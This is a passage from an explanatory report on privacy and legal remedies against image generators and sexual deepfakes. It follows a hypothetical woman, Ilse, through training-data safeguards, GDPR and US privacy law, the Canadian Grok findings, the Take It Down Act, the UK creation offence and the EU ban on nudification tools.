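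Adding noise to a photo may stop a casual user of one particular app from misusing it, but it would be unwise to rely on the noise when posting a picture one would otherwise keep private. Noise could not have helped Ilse, because her brother posted the jetty picture without it.

### Which position each safeguard protects

The last column shows whether the protection survives when people can download the model and change it.

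| Safeguard | Picture used for training | Name typed into a request | Photograph supplied by a user | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face blurring, opt-outs, deduplication | Partly | Partly, for well-known people | No | Yes, if done before training |
| Removing sexual pictures from training | Only for people in those pictures | Partly, against sexual scenes | Partly, against sexual scenes | Weakly; fine-tuning restores the ability |
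| Removing all people from training | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the model loses most of its uses | No, after fine-tuning |
| Erasing nudity | No | Partly | Hardly tested | Weakly |
| Erasing a person by name | No | Yes, for people on the list | No | Weakly |
| Erasing a person by face | No | Not its purpose | Promising in early experiments | Weakly |
| Checks on requests and results | No | Yes, with gaps | Yes, with gaps | No |
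| Refusing edits of real people | No | No | Yes, for the edits the company refuses | No |
| Matching known images | Yes, for listed abuse images | Only against further copies | Only against further copies | Yes, on sites that check uploads |
| Marks on generated pictures | No | Help to expose a fake | Help to expose a fake | Rarely |
| Protective noise | Slightly | No | Slightly, against some tools | Slightly |

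## What does the law require, and can a person enforce it?

Most of these safeguards are voluntary. In Europe, a developer needs a legal reason to train on Ilse Varrow's photograph, but in most of the United States it doesn't. The law is much stricter about sexual fakes. Britain punishes people who make them without consent, American platforms must take them down within 48 hours of a valid request, and the EU's ban on nudification tools took effect on 2 December 2026. But almost all of these rights help Ilse only after she has found the picture or worked out which company holds it.

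### Is a picture on the open web personal data?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Ilse's photograph with her name in the caption is personal data, even though anybody could see it. The GDPR does relax one rule for public information, but only for especially sensitive data, such as health or religion, and only if the person clearly made it public herself. That exception doesn't cover Ilse's photograph, because her brother posted it.

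A developer covered by the GDPR therefore needs one of the law's six legal grounds to train on the picture. It must tell Ilse that it has her data, unless this would take disproportionate effort, and it must respond if she asks to see the data or have it deleted, or objects to its use. Britain kept nearly the same rules after Brexit.

Hong and colleagues audited CommonPool to find out whether such laws apply to a real training set. They concluded that any large collection scraped from the web may contain personal data in the legal sense. Companies that train or deploy models with the collection could then have legal duties, as could the people who compiled it. The researchers think regulating collections may be more effective than dealing with each model separately, because one collection has so many users.

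American law weakens this argument. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and state privacy laws mostly exempt "publicly available" information. In California, this includes information that a business reasonably believes was lawfully made public by the person or by widely distributed media. It also includes information that the person gave to someone who then made it available, if the person didn't restrict it to a particular audience. A developer would argue that this covers Ilse's picture, because she let her brother take it and never told him to keep it in the family. Oregon's exemption is similar but doesn't cover information made available by such a recipient. Ilse would have a slightly better argument there, since a blog with thirty readers is hardly widely distributed media.

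Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink what "publicly available" means. Even the current wording may protect developers less than they assume, because it depends on how each item became public. Leaked medical records are not lawfully public, and a company that downloads billions of pictures can't check whether each one was made public lawfully. It can only say that it believed the web was generally public, and that belief is harder to call reasonable now that an audit has found passports and social security numbers in such a collection.

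An American in Ilse's position would still have little to enforce. California's right to deletion covers only information that a business collected from the person herself, and individuals can sue under the state's privacy law only after certain data breaches. Oregon leaves enforcement of its privacy law to its attorney general.

### Does a trained model still hold personal data?

Deleting a photograph from a collection doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The GDPR applies to the model itself only if the model counts as personal data, in which case the developer must justify keeping and distributing it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, addressed whether models count as personal data in Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request.

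The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. Such a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data, on purpose or by accident, by sending it requests. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

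Stable Diffusion 1.4 would probably fail this test, because researchers extracted photographs of real people from it using only captions. A model that can draw a film star from her name would probably fail too. A newer model with a well-cleaned training set might pass, although the Board gave no figure for how small the chance has to be. The Board said that a model built to reproduce data about particular people, such as one fine-tuned to imitate somebody's voice, cannot be anonymous. The same reasoning should cover an add-on file made to draw one woman's face.

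Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that a language model stores no personal data because its weights hold only statistical relations between fragments of words. Courts have since split over a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 the High Court in London ruled in a case brought by Getty Images that Stable Diffusion's weights are not an infringing copy of the training pictures, because the model does not store those pictures. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics, which they had reproduced nearly word for word in response to simple requests. Neither ruling concerns privacy, but they suggest that a claimant who can show a court the memorized item has a much better chance than one who can only say that it was in the training set.

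When a developer has trained a model unlawfully, the Board leaves the consequences to national regulators, who can fine the developer or order it to delete data or, in serious cases, the whole model. There is a US precedent for ordering a model deleted, though not an image generator. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app company Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on its users' pictures.

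### The developers' case for training without consent

Developers can't ask billions of people for permission, so in Europe they mostly rely on a legal ground called legitimate interest. A company has to show that its interest is lawful, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own.

There is a serious case that the training passes this test. Image generators are useful to many people, and a model trained without pictures of people is of little use. The developer doesn't want to know anything about Ilse in particular, and her picture changes the weights very slightly. If the developer also removes duplicates, replaces captions that contain names and lets people object, the training poses very little remaining risk to her. Requiring consent would in practice favour companies that already hold large collections of users'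 pictures under their own terms of service.

A higher regional court in Cologne accepted much of this reasoning in May 2025. A German consumer organisation had asked it to stop Meta from training AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users. The court refused, finding that Meta had a legitimate interest and no less intrusive way to pursue it that would be equally effective. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court examined the matter only briefly.

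The ruling is less helpful to a developer that used LAION-5B. Meta had told its users about the plan and given them a way to object. Ilse has no account with the developer, never received a notice, and didn't know that her picture was in a collection. The Board's opinion treats such facts as relevant to what a person could reasonably expect, and warns that public availability alone doesn't determine this. Ilse could also challenge the developer's claim that it needs her photograph, since it could license pictures of people who have agreed.

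In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing into the GDPR that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop AI, subject to safeguards. No court seems to have applied the legitimate interest test to an image generator trained on web photographs like Ilse's.

### Whose information is a fake picture?

A fake nude of Ilse contains her real face and an invented body. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada had to decide in the Grok case whether privacy law covers such a picture at all, and if so, who has to answer for it. The findings of June 2026 build up in four steps:

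1. Canada's privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, defines personal information as information about an identifiable individual. A deepfake appears to be about a particular person, so it is her personal information even if what it shows never happened.
2. A company needs a person's express consent for sensitive information, for uses she wouldn't reasonably expect, and where there is a real risk of significant harm. Any one of these may be enough, and sexual deepfakes involve all three.
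3. X Corp. and xAI collect the pictures and requests, and they built, host and offer the tool as a business. They therefore have to make sure that the person shown has consented, even though a user typed the request.
4. Apart from consent, a company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. Offering an image editor is a legitimate business, but letting it make sexual deepfakes without consent is not, because the harm far outweighs the benefit and better safeguards would have cost about the same.

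In discussing expectations, the Commissioner gives the example of someone who shares a vacation photo with friends and family, and adds that the people in such pictures may not have posted them. Ilse's situation is almost the same.

The companies objected mainly to the third step. They argued that the user who asks for an image is the one who collects, uses and discloses the information, and that the companies did not need anyone's consent because users make the images for personal and artistic purposes. The Commissioner pointed to the companies' own privacy policies, in which xAI says that it may collect the files users upload and Grok's outputs. The companies' purpose is commercial even if a user's purpose is personal.

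The Commissioner accepted that checking consent may be impractical on a service like X, but held that this doesn't reduce the companies' obligations, because they chose to build the service that way. A company that can't check consent therefore has to prevent the images. This rule seems right for sexual pictures, but it would be hard to apply to ordinary edits such as brightening a wedding picture, where nobody asks every guest for consent. The investigation deliberately did not cover other deepfakes.

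The reasoning also holds only if the company runs the tool. If Ilse's colleague edits the photograph at home with an open-weight model, the model's developer never receives it, so the third step would not apply to the developer. The colleague might then be the only person responsible, and privacy laws like the GDPR and PIPEDA generally exempt what people do for purely personal purposes.

Under PIPEDA, the Commissioner can investigate and make recommendations but can't issue binding orders or fines. The companies refused the recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine. To force them to comply, the Commissioner would have to take the matter to the Federal Court, which can order a company to change its practices and award damages.

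### Laws on sexual images

Lawmakers have moved faster to regulate sexual images than model training. Some of the new rules apply to the person who makes or posts the image, and others to the platform that hosts it or the company that supplies the tool.

| Law | In force | Who is bound | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act, criminal part | 19 May 2025 | Anyone | Bans publishing, or threatening to publish, intimate images without consent, including realistic fakes |
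| US Take It Down Act, removal part | 19 May 2026 | Sites and apps built around users' posts | Requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
| US DEFIANCE Act | Not yet law | People who make or share sexual fakes | Would let victims sue for damages |
| UK creation offence | 6 February 2026 | Anyone | Bans creating, or asking for, an intimate image without consent |
| UK measures on hash matching | 30 September 2026 | Platforms within their scope | Recommend automatic checks for known intimate images |
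| EU ban on nudification tools | 2 December 2026 | Companies that supply the tools or use them professionally | Bans AI systems that make intimate images without explicit consent |

The Take It Down Act covers real intimate images and fakes that a reasonable person couldn't tell from real ones. People who publish these images face up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult, or up to three if the person is a minor. To have an image removed, the victim sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that she didn't consent. The platform must then remove it and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The FTC enforces this duty, and the victim can't sue under the Act if the platform ignores her request.

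The definition of an intimate image requires visible genitals, a visible adult female nipple, sexual conduct or something similar, so a picture of someone in a bikini does not qualify. The removal duty was not yet in force in January 2026, but even if it had been, it would not have covered most of the pictures that Grok posted that month.

Since 2022, federal law has let victims sue over real intimate images, but it is unclear whether it covers fakes. The DEFIANCE Act would make clear that victims can sue over fakes, and would set damages of up to $150,000, or $250,000 in cases connected with assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill in 2024, but it lapsed. The Senate passed it again in January 2026, and the House of Representatives hasn't passed it.

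Britain already banned sharing intimate images without consent or threatening to share them. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, notes that the new offence also covers creating or requesting such images without consent. If Ilse's colleague makes a fake nude of her and never shows it to anyone, he commits a crime in Britain but not under the Take It Down Act.

The UK regulator, Ofcom, also announced a recommendation that certain sites and apps match uploads against hashes of known illegal intimate images (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*, 2026). Digital Watch's *UK regulator updates online safety guidance on AI-generated intimate imagery* reports that Ofcom suggested using the StopNCII list. Platforms may use another method because the measure is part of a code of practice. Ofcom (2026) warned in September that platforms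 without hash matching must prove that their own systems curb such images, and it opened an enforcement programme to check.

### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The EU added its ban to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission's original proposal of November 2025 didn't include a ban. The member states' governments added it to the proposal in March 2026, two months after the flood of Grok images, and the European Parliament proposed a similar one. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July with a grace period that ended on 2 December.

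The AI Act's ban covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic pictures, videos or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities. There is an exception if the person has given "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" (quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). According to Cuatrecasas, the ban doesn't cover changes to an existing picture that expose no more of the body than before, so software may still brighten an intimate photograph.

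Under the European Parliament's *AI Act*, providers may offer a general image editor only if it has adequate technical safeguards against making this material. The ban's effect on companies like xAI, OpenAI and Google will depend on which safeguards count as adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

According to the European Commission's 2 December notice, *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement of the ban. Individuals can complain to them or go directly to court, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. On the same day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep nudification apps off their services.

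Early enforcement looks weak. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited nudification sites still worked in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. They had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seem to handle consent by having the user tick a box. The reporters tested ten sites with a generated picture of a woman, to avoid undressing a real person. None refused because of the content, and six returned a nude for free.

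The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the ban protects only identifiable people. But it shows how hard it is to check whether sites comply. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators need either to see how the sites process uploads or to have a legal way to test them with real photographs that people have donated.

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that, one day into the ban, only one leading site, which was subject to Estonian law, appeared to have closed. Ireland's AI Office, which should be central to enforcement because many technology companies have their European headquarters there, was five months old. Austria had not yet named an authority, according to *Schilling/Grüne* (2026), a press release from its Green party, Die Grünen. One day is too short to judge a ban, but a site owner in the British Virgin Islands, like ClothOff's,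 faces little risk from a country with no authority to enforce it. Italy's data protection regulator had already used the GDPR in October 2025 to order ClothOff to stop processing Italian users' data.

The ban also has little effect on private users, because the AI Act mostly excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. Whether Ilse's colleague commits a crime depends on the country he lives in. A separate EU directive requires every member state to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes with the public by June 2027, if the sharing is likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish someone who makes one without sharing it.

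### Free-speech objections

The removal requirement in the Take It Down Act drew the most criticism. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy & Technology, two American digital rights groups, warned that platforms would delete anything reported, because 48 hours is too short to check a claim and there is no penalty for deleting too much. Even the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which supports victims of image abuse and welcomed the criminal provisions, thought people would misuse the removal requirement. President Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself.

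Supporters of the Take It Down Act point to American copyright law, which has required platforms to remove reported material since 1998 without ending online speech. But the comparison partly supports the critics, because the Act, unlike copyright law, does not penalise people who knowingly file false claims or let the person who posted the material challenge its removal.

A better reply is that wrongly leaving a fake nude up does much more harm than wrongly removing a legitimate picture. A platform can restore the legitimate picture, but if it leaves a fake nude up for a week while it checks, classmates or colleagues will already have copies. Congress could have met the objection with little harm to victims by keeping the 48-hour deadline and punishing false requests.

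Bans on sexual fakes also raise a constitutional question. Courts in Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld bans on sharing real intimate images, largely because sharing them exposes something private. Sharing a fake doesn't reveal anything true, so defenders of the newer laws may have to argue that it resembles defamation or impersonation. They have a reasonable case when viewers can't tell the fake from a photograph, which is probably why Congress limited the Act to convincing fakes. A law like Britain's, which makes it a crime merely to create such an image, would be harder to defend in the United States, because the Supreme Court has protected what adults possess at home, except for child sexual abuse material.

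Laws against tools can also restrict adults who have agreed to the images. The EU ban allows for explicit consent, but no provider has a reliable way to check it, so most will probably refuse all sexual images of real people. Some performers will lose a lawful use as a result, although that loss seems small next to the harm of making fake nude images of strangers. Blocking whole websites would affect far more speech, and Ofcom says it is unlikely to ask courts for such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression.

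### The investigations of X and xAI

Four European investigations, as well as the Canadian one, followed the Grok images. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on 12 January 2026 and had not reached a provisional finding by mid-October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had discovered that some age-restricted pornography on X was visible to users who hadn't proved they were adults, and X fixed this. Ofcom then set aside its questions about children's access to pornography to concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of X's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

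The Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces, covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography. It mostly doesn't cover a chatbot that makes a picture for one person without searching the web. Ofcom could therefore act on the fakes that people saw on X, but it can't investigate how the separate Grok app makes illegal images for a user in private, unless the rules on pornography apply.

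The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened investigations of both X and xAI on 3 February. It is looking at how the companies developed Grok, how people used it, and whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, so it could produce a decision on training as well as on fakes. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises X under the GDPR for the whole EU, opened an inquiry into the sexualised images later that month. It had been examining since April 2025 whether X could lawfully train Grok on public posts.

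The European Commission began its investigation under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* explains that this law covers Grok because the chatbot is built into X, a large platform, but doesn't cover a separate nudification app. It is unclear how far the Commission's investigation, the Irish inquiries and the British data protection case have progressed.

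### What one person can do

Suppose Ilse lives in the EU, where she has more rights over the use of her personal data in training than most Americans do. Someone has told her that a fake nude of her is circulating, and she wants to remove both the fake and the photograph used to make it.

She should start with the website, where her brother can delete the jetty picture in a minute. If another site has copied it, she can demand its removal under the GDPR. The site must normally answer within a month, but the demand only works if the owner responds. She can also ask search engines to stop listing the page under her name. None of this affects copies that crawlers and strangers have already saved, and traces of the picture can remain after the page is gone.

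Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites connected with sexual deepfakes for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. Traces of 26 members persisted in search engines, which still listed pages on sites that no longer existed. The study's headline figure, that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, should be read with care, because only eight members, all women, had fake sexual images of themselves on a working page. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed their portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification app.

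If her photograph is in LAION's dataset, Ilse can also ask LAION to remove the entry. She has a better claim than the reply to the patient with the leaked medical records suggests. Even if LAION doesn't host the picture, a caption with her name next to the photograph's web address is information about an identifiable person. LAION could answer that it serves research, which the GDPR partly exempts from deletion requests. If it agrees to remove the entry, later versions of the dataset will leave her out. The GDPR also requires LAION to tell those who received the old version, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and LAION doesn't know who most of them are.

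If a company did its own web scraping, Ilse doesn't know whom to ask. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but for scraped data the summary lists only the largest sources, so it would not include a blog with thirty readers.

The law helps Ilse most on platforms, because the fake is visible there and somebody can take it down. Shultz and colleagues point out that American and British rules now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while EU law sets no deadline. Ilse can report the picture to any large platform and give its hash to StopNCII. She can also go to the police or sue the colleague, if she can show that he made it.

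She has to find and report each copy herself, so these tools fail when she doesn't know where the picture is. They are also weak against the small, often offshore sites where Shultz and colleagues say most of the harm occurs, and they don't cover a private chat or a file on the colleague's laptop. If the picture shows her in a bikini, or kissing a man she has never met, many of the laws on intimate images don't apply. She would have to rely on defamation, privacy or harassment law, or on the platform's own rules.

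Finally, Ilse can ask a developer to delete her data from the model itself, but the developer will probably reply that the model is anonymous or that it can't find her in it. To prove otherwise, she would have to get the model to reproduce her photograph, which it almost certainly won't do for one picture from one blog. A membership test would be too unreliable to help.

If a regulator did side with her, the developer could retrain or alter the hosted version, but not the copies of an open-weight model that people have downloaded. Retraining would not stop the colleague either, because he supplied the photograph himself. She has a much stronger claim when someone has made a fine-tuned file to draw her. The site that hosts the file can delete it, but its maker can upload it elsewhere under another name.
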